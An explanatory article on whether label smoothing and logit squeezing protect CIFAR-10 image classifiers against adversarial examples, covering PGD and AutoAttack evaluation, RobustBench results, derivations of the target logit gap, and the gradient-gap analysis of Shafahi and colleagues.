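# Label smoothing and logit regularisation as defences against adversarial examples on CIFAR-10

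## What is under attack, and how is robustness measured?

Logit regularisation is a family of methods for training neural-network classifiers so that their raw class scores, called logits, stay small or close together. The best-known method is label smoothing, which trains the network on labels that give the correct class somewhat less than full probability. Another, logit squeezing, adds a penalty on large logits to the training loss. Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups reported that these methods protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, their networks kept 40 to 75% accuracy under an attack that reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to roughly zero, even though they were not trained on adversarial examples. How well these percentages measure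 robustness depends on the attack used.

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives it as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the best classification accuracy on unaltered images at about 100%.

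### From logits to a loss

For every image the network computes one logit per class, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three classes and the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

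Training also needs a single number for how wrong the network is on an image with true class $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

If the picture does show a cat, the loss is $-\log 0.67$, or about 0.41. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logit gap is the logit of the true class minus the logit of another class. It matters for an attack because the network misclassifies the image once any such gap falls below zero. The gap between cat and dog is 1 here.

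Multiplying all the logits by ten does not change the predicted class either, but it cuts the loss from 0.41 to about 0.00005. So the loss depends on the size of the logits as well as their order. An attack guided by the loss is therefore also affected by their size, which is a problem when the defence being tested works by changing it.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

The formal definition is short. In the version of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an image $z$ is adversarial for a correctly classified image $x$ of class $c$ if

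$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x, z) \leq \epsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D}$$

where $g_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, $d$ is a measure of distance, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of valid images.

On CIFAR-10 the usual distance is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value, and the usual limit is 8/255. The attacker may raise or lower each of the 3,072 values independently, and all at the same time, by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Some papers write the limit as 0.031 because many networks take pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, explain that the limit is kept small so that researchers can assume the true class is unchanged and don't have to relabel every altered image by hand.

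Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) uses this setting throughout, but it allows 16 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 instead of 8, so its percentages are not directly comparable with most others. In a transferred attack, an attacker without access to the network trains a substitute on similar data, computes adversarial examples against the substitute, and applies them to the real target.

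### One step, then many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, credit to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the network's weights. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to lower the loss. FGSM keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to raise it. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every colour value moves by the full 8 steps, up or down. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no perturbation within the limit could raise it more. Real losses are nonlinear, so a single large change to the pixels can easily miss the points where the loss is highest.

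Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the long stride with a series of short ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \eta \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. For example, if a colour value is 120 in the original image, the attack may change it to anything between 112 and 128.

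1. The attack draws a random starting point within the limit, say 125.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current image. Suppose the entry for this value is positive.
3. It adds the step size, here 2, which gives 127.
4. At the next step the gradient is positive again. The sum is 129, outside the range, and the projection sets the value to 128.
5. The attack repeats this for a fixed number of steps, with all 3,072 values moving together, and the value turns back down if the sign of its gradient flips.

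Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 during training on CIFAR-10 and 20 steps of the same size for their hardest test.

Summers and Dinneen call the random start critical. If the attack always begins at the original image, a network trained against it can become robust only at the training images, where its gradients mislead the attack (an instance of gradient masking). The random start also lets the tester repeat the attack from different points and keep the most harmful result, so an image counts as misclassified if even one of twenty runs succeeds. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from a single start, 90.4% against 40 steps from twenty starts, and 89.3% against 100 steps from twenty starts.

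### Why a failed attack proves little

Those MNIST figures come from the same network, and only the attack changed between them. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under an attack, therefore depends on both the network and the attack.

The quantity of interest is worst-case accuracy, the share of images for which no permitted perturbation causes an error. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the image is vulnerable, but an attack can also fail when such an example exists. Even if only whole brightness steps count, each of an image's 3,072 values has up to 17 permitted settings, which gives about $10^{3780}$ candidate images, and a 20-step attack evaluates only a couple of dozen of them. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues add that the bound can be arbitrarily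 loose, because a better attack may exist that nobody has tried.

Some methods give a lower bound on robustness by proving that no perturbation within the limit can change the network's answer on a given image. Mosbach and colleagues note that this bound is usually too small to be useful unless the network is trained to maximise it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, includes one CIFAR-10 network trained this way. Its proven accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under the strongest attack listed is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

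Most researchers therefore work with upper bounds and disagree about how tight they are. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated, more harmful points might exist. Their evidence came from networks with ordinary training and networks trained against attacks, so their findings don't necessarily extend to networks trained with another loss. Mosbach and colleagues found that PGD's results on networks with logit regularisation depended heavily on its settings. They recommend searching over step sizes and numbers of steps, then running the attack with many restarts.

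### Adversarial training and its price

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images that an attack generates afresh for each batch. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches the set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted perturbations for the $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and the weights then take a normal gradient step on the resulting images. Danskin's theorem justifies taking the gradient at the perturbed point when the loss is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still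 fell steadily in the experiments.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under white-box attacks, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Transferred attacks reduced accuracy less. It was 64.2% on 7-step PGD examples computed on an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% on examples computed on a copy with ordinary training.

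This robustness takes a lot of computation to achieve. Summers and Dinneen count $N + 1$ forward and backward passes per update for adversarial training with $N$ attack steps, one for each attack step and one to change the weights. Ordinary training needs only one pass in each direction. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 7 steps, so it needed eight times as many passes as ordinary training, and $N$ is typically between 5 and 20. Training against the one-step FGSM would need only twice as many, but when Mądry and colleagues tried this at larger perturbation limits, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD.

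Label smoothing and logit squeezing are appealing substitutes for adversarial training because they need less computation. Label smoothing changes the labels, logit squeezing adds one term to the loss, and neither needs an extra pass through the network. Adversarial training has since become faster too. The CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench has three entries marked as focusing on fast adversarial training, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 44.83%, about the level of Mądry and colleagues' method.

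### AutoAttack

Two defence papers rarely report the same measurement if each tester chooses the step size, number of steps and number of restarts. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to remove those choices. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled while the step size stayed the same. Each run lasts 100 steps.

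The two versions differ in the loss they climb. One uses cross-entropy, which has a known weakness as a guide. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

and when $p_y$ is very close to 1 every term is close to zero, so rounding in the computer's arithmetic can wipe the gradient out. The other version uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed for the purpose, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

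$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the smallest logit gap. For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0 the DLR loss is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after multiplying the logits by ten. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of this loss, which steers the image towards one chosen wrong class at a time. It does so for nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

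The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, again with nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It needs only the network's output scores, so misleading gradients cannot affect it.

Changing the loss mattered more than improving the step size. Over 43 networks with defences against L-infinity attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy, 54.00% under Auto-PGD on the same loss, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD on the DLR loss. The difference between losses was far larger on one CIFAR-10 network, where Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the targeted DLR loss. When Croce and Hein ran the full set of attacks on 49 published networks, robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one, and more than ten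 percentage points below it for 13. Adversarial training held up comparatively well, with a network of the kind Mądry and colleagues had introduced keeping 44.04% robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the accuracy it measures is only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. The maintainers of RobustBench, who rank networks by AutoAttack accuracy, therefore generally admit only defences that have non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at test time, because other defences often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the network more robust. They also invite attacks designed for a particular defence, and record the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. One network on RobustBench had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from the network it was derived from lowered this to 64.20%.

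On 2 April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at the 8/255 limit was a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Another group's variant of it had reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adapted attack cut that to 73.10%. The ordinary network at the bottom of the list had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026), a July comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the list, the same number as in April, so the list may not have changed much since then.

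A perfect score may be out of reach at this limit. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the adversarial images that their best network got wrong, and the people also got many of them wrong, which suggests that a change of 8 brightness steps can sometimes make an image hard to recognise. This weakens the assumption behind the limit and makes 73.71% a better result than it looks. It also makes the early claims for logit regularisation more surprising. Those claims ranged from 40 to 75% under PGD, and the top of that range is above the best figure on the leaderboard, even though the networks were trained with an ordinary amount of compute.

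## What do label smoothing and logit squeezing do to the logits?

Label smoothing began as a way to raise accuracy on ordinary images. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced it for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes. They started from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit:

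$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The gradient is zero only when the network's probabilities equal the label, and the softmax reaches a probability of 1 only if the true class's logit is infinitely far above the rest. Training therefore keeps widening the logit gaps, however confident the network already is. Szegedy and colleagues expected this to cause overfitting. They also expected it to make the network slow to adapt, because the gradient never exceeds 1 in size while the gaps keep growing.

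Their remedy was to mix the label with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

A smoothed label is the average label you would get if you discarded the true label with probability $\alpha$ and drew a new one at random from all $K$ classes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing cut the error rate on ImageNet by about 0.2 percentage points.

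Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, credit a 2016 book chapter by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow with shifting the use of label smoothing from accuracy to security. The chapter used it as a less computationally demanding replacement for defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs of another. Label smoothing seems to have added a small amount of robustness, according to *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), which Goodfellow also co-wrote.

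Logit squeezing came out of a control experiment. Kannan and colleagues were testing a form of adversarial training that pulls the logits of an image and its attacked version together. To find out how much the pulling alone contributed, they removed the adversarial examples and paired ordinary training images at random, so that most pairs came from two different classes. For a batch of $m$ images, this clean logit pairing minimises

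$$\mathrm{CE} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \big\lVert z(x_i) - z(x_{i+m/2}) \big\rVert^2$$

There is no obvious reason to want a cat and a truck to have similar logits, and Kannan and colleagues were surprised when the control gave high robustness on two datasets of digits. They guessed that the pairing term worked by making all the logits smaller, and tried penalising the norm of the logits directly. They describe this second method, logit squeezing, only in words. Shafahi and colleagues write its loss for a batch as

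$$\mathrm{CE} + \beta\,\lVert Z \rVert_F$$

where $Z$ holds the logits of the whole batch and the Frobenius norm $\lVert Z \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

A short calculation supports the guess. The expected squared distance between the logit vectors of two independently drawn images is twice the variance of the logits across the dataset. If each logit averages zero over the dataset, that variance is the average squared norm of the logit vector, so clean logit pairing with weight $\lambda$ amounts to penalising the squared norm with weight $2\lambda$.

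### Two ways of writing a smoothed label

Papers define smoothing strength in two ways, and confusing them can cause serious errors on CIFAR-10. Szegedy and colleagues spread the weight $\alpha$ over all $K$ classes, including the true one. Shafahi and colleagues do the same, as do Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*. Summers and Dinneen instead define the strength $s$ as the total probability taken from the true class, which leaves that class with $1-s$ and gives each wrong class $s/(K-1)$. Kannan and colleagues also use this definition.

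Under the first convention a fraction $1/K$ of the weight $\alpha$ returns to the true class, so the amount actually taken away is

$$s = \alpha\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

With 1,000 classes, $\alpha$ and $s$ are almost identical, but with ten classes $s$ is 10% smaller than $\alpha$. Fu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.9$ for their main experiments, which gives the true class a label of 0.19 and each wrong class 0.09, so $s = 0.81$. Someone who mistook that 0.9 for $s$ would give every class a label of 0.1, and a network can learn nothing from such labels. Summers and Dinneen used $s = 0.75$ for their logit measurements, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.83$.

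### The target gap

A smoothed label has no zeros or ones in it, so a network can match it with finite logits. Fu and colleagues show this by rewriting the loss in terms of the logit gaps, $M_i = z_y - z_i$ for each wrong class $i$. The softmax implies $\log p_i = \log p_y - M_i$, and substituting this into the cross-entropy with a smoothed label gives

$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \neq y} M_i + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

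The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy. It falls as the gaps grow, but more and more slowly. The first term comes from the smoothing and rises at the constant rate $\alpha/K$ for each unit of gap. Beyond some point, widening a gap costs more than it saves. The derivative with respect to the gap for one wrong class $u$ locates that point:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_u} = \frac{\alpha}{K} - \frac{e^{-M_u}}{1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-M_i}}$$

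The fraction on the right is $p_u$, the probability that the network gives to class $u$. The derivative is therefore zero when $p_u = \alpha/K$. This holds for every wrong class, so all the gaps are equal, and the true class has the remaining probability, $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$. Because the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits, the common gap is

$$M^* = \ln\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \ln\Big(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

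For ten classes, $M^*$ is $\ln 91$, or about 4.5, at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\ln 2.11$, or about 0.75, at $\alpha = 0.9$. It goes to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and to infinity as $\alpha$ approaches 0, which corresponds to ordinary training, without smoothing.

Fu and colleagues did not work out this formula, but they measured the approximate range of the logits in networks trained at ten smoothing strengths. Their ranges make a good test of it:

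| α | Label of the true class | Target gap M* | Measured logit range | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | infinite | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.71 | −0.45 to 3.5 | 3.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 2.77 | −0.35 to 2.5 | 2.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 2.04 | −0.25 to 2.0 | 2.25 |
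| 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.67 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.25 | −0.14 to 1.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

At every positive α, the width is between 3% and 12% larger than the target gap. Some excess is expected because a range includes extreme values as well as typical ones. The positions of the ranges are also consistent with the target gap. If an image's ten logits sum to zero, the true class's logit should be nine tenths of the gap and the other nine should each be minus one tenth of it. For $\alpha = 0.9$, these values are 0.67 and −0.07, and the measured ends of the range are 0.7 and −0.08. The loss does not push the sum away from zero, because the gradients $p_k - q_k$ always sum to zero over the classes.

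Summers and Dinneen found similar results on CIFAR-10. Their network's logits spanned roughly 20 units without smoothing and 1.2 with $s = 0.75$, where the target gap is $\ln 3$, or 1.1. The smoothed network's logits also fell into two separate clumps, unlike the ordinary network's. This is consistent with the formula, under which each image should have one logit at the upper value and nine at the lower one. Summers and Dinneen suggest that such consistent logits may contribute to robustness, although they did not test this separately.

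Small logit gaps come from heavy smoothing and few classes, and the usual form of label smoothing has a milder effect. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares two ImageNet networks, one trained without label smoothing and one with a smoothing strength of 0.1. With 1,000 classes, the target gap at that strength is about 9.1. On validation images, the gap between the smoothed network's highest logit and the average of the others centred on that value, with fewer extremes than in the unsmoothed network. A gap of 9.1 is twelve times the target on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.9$, so the smoothing that most people use to improve accuracy leaves the logits much further apart than the smoothing in the defence experiments.

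### A target for the gaps, a penalty on the size

Label smoothing constrains only the differences between logits. Adding 100 to each of the cat picture's logits of 2, 1 and 0 would raise their norm from 2.2 to 175 without changing the loss at any smoothing strength. Comparing label smoothing with logit squeezing, Kannan and colleagues note that label smoothing allows very large logits as long as the resulting probabilities are smooth. This matters less for trained networks, since the logits that Fu and colleagues measured stayed close to zero.

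If the norm of an image's logits is $r$, the gap between any two of them is at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$. So if logit squeezing shrinks the logits towards zero, the gaps shrink towards zero too.

Squeezing also leads to a finite gap, even though nobody specifies one in advance. The calculation is simplest with a penalty of $\beta$ times the squared norm of each image's logits. With ten classes, the best logits again consist of one high value and nine equal low ones that add up to zero. Their squared norm is $0.9M^2$, and the gap settles where

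$$1 - p_y = 1.8\,\beta M$$

A penalty weight of about 0.01 gives a logit gap of 4.5, the same as label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$. A weight of 0.6 gives a gap of 0.75, the same as $\alpha = 0.9$. These weights don't apply to the loss used by Shafahi and colleagues, who penalise the norm itself and compute it over the whole batch, so the effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the batch size. Label smoothing is easier to set because its target gap depends only on $\alpha$ and the number of classes.

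### What finite targets do to a linear classifier

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, put the two methods into one formula. They write the loss for a single example as

$$\ell(z, y) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(z, y) + \alpha f(z)$$

where $f$ is a convex function that treats all classes alike. Label smoothing is the case

$$f(z) = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

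which is smallest when all the logits are equal, whatever their common value. The squared norm, which Beck and colleagues use in their experiments, is smallest only when all the logits are zero. Both choices give each class a finite target, with one high logit for the class itself and equal low logits for the rest.

Their theorems concern linear classifiers, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, with its sign flipped for one class so that a positive value means a correct answer. Without a penalty, if a linear boundary separates the training data perfectly, gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector, and its direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. With a penalty, every example has the same best logit $z^*$. One set of weights usually can't give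 every example exactly that logit, so training clusters the logits around $z^*$.

How tight that cluster can be depends on the direction of the weights. Doubling the weights doubles both the mean $\mu$ of the logits and their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the ratio $\sigma/\mu$ depends on direction alone, and the length of the weights only slides the cluster towards or away from the target. If the data are Gaussian, the mean and standard deviation determine the expected loss completely. Because the loss is convex, more spread around the same mean can't lower it. The best weights therefore have the smallest possible $\sigma/\mu$, and the direction that achieves this is

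$$S \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu_x$$

where $\mu_x$ is the mean of the inputs, after the same sign flip, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method from 1936 that looks for the direction in which two classes lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each.

The proof needs either Gaussian data or an exactly quadratic loss. With a quadratic loss, the data can have any distribution, as long as there are more examples than input dimensions. Label smoothing on photographs meets neither condition, but Beck and colleagues argue that the result should hold approximately, because almost any such loss is close to quadratic near its minimum. In simulations with heavy-tailed noise, the direction of the weights changed abruptly once $\alpha$ rose above zero, then changed little as $\alpha$ increased further. This would explain why the exact form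 and strength of the penalty often make little difference to accuracy on unaltered data.

Beck and colleagues also tested the theory on CIFAR-10 images. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet to turn each image into 512 features, then trained only a linear classifier on 1,000 images and tested it on 9,000. Test accuracy jumped when they introduced a squared-norm penalty and then levelled off. When they scaled up the part of the features unrelated to the differences between class means, the classifier without a penalty lost a lot of accuracy and the one with a penalty lost less.

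That is robustness to random variation, not to an attacker. In the theory, if the irrelevant noise doubles, training halves the weights on it and the test logits stay the same. This works only because the noise is the same in training and testing. An adversarial perturbation is added after training, when the weights can no longer adjust, and the attacker chooses it to exploit those weights. Beck and colleagues do not analyse this case, and they leave networks that learn their own features to future work. For linear classifiers, their result may even be a reason for caution, because the maximum-margin separator keeps the nearest training point as far from the boundary as possible in straight-line distance, and a classifier that clusters its logits around a target gives up that guarantee.

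## Could smaller logits make a network harder to fool?

At α = 0.9, label smoothing shrinks the range of a CIFAR-10 network's logits from about 20 to 0.78. Dividing the ordinary network's logits by 25 would give about the same range without retraining. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack, points out that such rescaling changes neither a classifier's decisions nor its adversarial examples. So if label smoothing and logit squeezing make a network more robust, they must do something besides shrinking its logits.

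Scaling a network's logits can change its measured robustness without changing its predicted classes, because PGD usually follows the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the size of the logits. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were zero in almost every entry, and the attack was ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, the attack worked much better.

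Very small logits can also make PGD less effective. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021), a study of training sets with many images of some classes and few of others, attributes some apparent gains in robustness to PGD's sensitivity to both stretched and compressed logits. Methods that normalised or rescaled the classifier had impressive accuracy under PGD but ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack. So a defence that compresses logits could do well against PGD without making the network any more robust.

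### The logit gap divided by the gradient gap

Shafahi and colleagues use a linear approximation to estimate how large a perturbation has to be to succeed. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the true class's logit $z_y$ by about $\delta^T \nabla_x z_y$, and the logit $z_j$ of a wrong class by about $\delta^T \nabla_x z_j$. The wrong class overtakes the true one when

$$z_y + \delta^T \nabla_x z_y < z_j + \delta^T \nabla_x z_j$$

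or, after rearranging,

$$z_y - z_j < \delta^T(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y)$$

The left side is the logit gap, and the right side is the amount by which the perturbation closes it. Under a limit of $\epsilon$, an FGSM-style step closes the most, moving every colour value the full distance according to the sign of its entry in $\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$. Each entry then contributes $\epsilon$ times its absolute value, and the sum is $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm. Setting the two sides equal gives the smallest perturbation that should succeed:

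$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}$$

The denominator is the gradient gap, which measures how fast a small perturbation can close the logit gap. With ten classes, each image has nine of these ratios, and the smallest one matters.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a network with a logit gap of 10 and a gradient gap of 2,000 has an $\epsilon_L$ of 0.005, a little more than one brightness step. Dividing all the logits by ten also divides their gradients by ten, so $\epsilon_L$ stays the same. But if the logit gap is ten times smaller and the gradient gap is a hundred times smaller (1 and 20), $\epsilon_L$ is 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness steps, which is above the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031).

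Smaller logits can accompany greater robustness if the gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor than the logit gap. Label smoothing sets a target only for the logit gap, which is the numerator of $\epsilon_L$. For $\epsilon_L$ to exceed 8/255, the gradient gap must stay below about 144 at $\alpha = 0.1$, where the target logit gap is 4.5, and below about 24 at $\alpha = 0.9$, where the target is 0.75.

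### What adversarial training does to the ratio

A defence can raise $\epsilon_L$ by widening the logit gap or by narrowing the gradient gap. The gradient gap narrows if both gradients get smaller or become more alike. Shafahi and colleagues call the similarity between the gradients "gradient coherence". If the two gradients are nearly the same, any perturbation that lowers the true class's logit also lowers the wrong class's logit, and the true class stays ahead.

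Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks the logit gap on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although widening it looks like the obvious choice. The gradients shrink much more, so $\epsilon_L$ rises. The researchers attribute the smaller gaps to the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. A network makes more errors when an attack perturbs all its training images, so moderate probabilities give a lower loss. Stronger attacks during training made the logits smaller still.

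Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. After adversarial training, many logit gaps were close to zero and few were larger than five. Within such a network, however, the images with large gaps were the ones that withstood attack. Late in training, the gaps on training images grew to resemble those of an ordinary network, yet the network stayed robust, although its gaps on test images remained small. Seguin and colleagues still consider small gaps overall a requirement for robustness. Their results fit at least as well with small gaps being a by-product of adversarial training, in which case producing them by other means might not help.

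### Why the imitation needs noise

In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reduced the logit gap whenever it reduced the gradient gap, so they suspected that the two are linked. If they are, regularising the logits directly might also shrink the gradients, without training on adversarial examples.

In their MNIST measurements, label smoothing alone narrowed the gradient gap, but the logit gap also shrank sharply and $\epsilon_L$ fell slightly. PGD still reduced the accuracy of these networks to zero. Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images without label smoothing mainly widened the logit gap. Combining noise with label smoothing greatly reduced the gradient gap, with gradients that were both smaller and better aligned. Logit squeezing with noise also made the gradients smaller and, surprisingly for a penalty on large logits, widened the logit gap.

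Shafahi and colleagues explain that adding noisy copies of the training images extends the regularisation to the space around those images. Real photographs occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and a penalty computed only on training images constrains the network only in that region. Adversarial images lie just outside it.

A short calculation suggests why noise and smoothing should work better together than separately. Take two classes, and let $M$ be the logit gap and $p$ the probability of the true class. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every colour value shifts the gap by a random amount with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla_x M \rVert_2^2$, if the logits are roughly linear over that distance. The curvature of the loss as a function of $M$ is $p(1-p)$, with or without smoothing. On average, the noise therefore adds about

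$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\, p(1-p)\, \lVert \nabla_x M \rVert_2^2$$

to the loss. This is a penalty on the gradient of the logit gap, and its weight depends on the network's confidence. Ordinary training pushes $p$ towards 1, where the penalty fades away. At $p = 0.9999$ the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0001. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and two classes, the smoothed label is 0.55 and the factor stays near 0.25, about 2,500 times as large. The approximation is rough for the noise in the CIFAR-10 experiments, which had a standard deviation of 20 to 40 brightness steps.

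Random noise is still a weak substitute for an attacker. Suppose every entry of $\nabla_x M$ has the same size $a$, measured per brightness step. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 steps typically changes the gap by $20a\sqrt{3072}$, or about $1{,}100a$, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker limited to 8 steps can make every change move the gap in the same direction, for a total of $8 \times 3072a$, or about $24{,}600a$. Training with random noise therefore almost never includes a perturbation as harmful as a deliberate one.

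The amount of noise also involves a trade-off. Shafahi and colleagues found that less noise gave a larger $\epsilon_L$ and better results against FGSM, while more noise gave better results against multi-step attacks. They attribute the better multi-step results to the regularisation reaching further from the training images.

Seguin and colleagues tested more directly whether logits of the right size are enough for robustness. They trained a student network, on unaltered images only, to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained teacher. Under the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, the teacher had 41.5% robust accuracy and the student 30.4%. They then kept the teacher's logit values for each image but reassigned them to match an ordinary network's ranking of the classes. Students trained on these targets had 0.00% robust accuracy.

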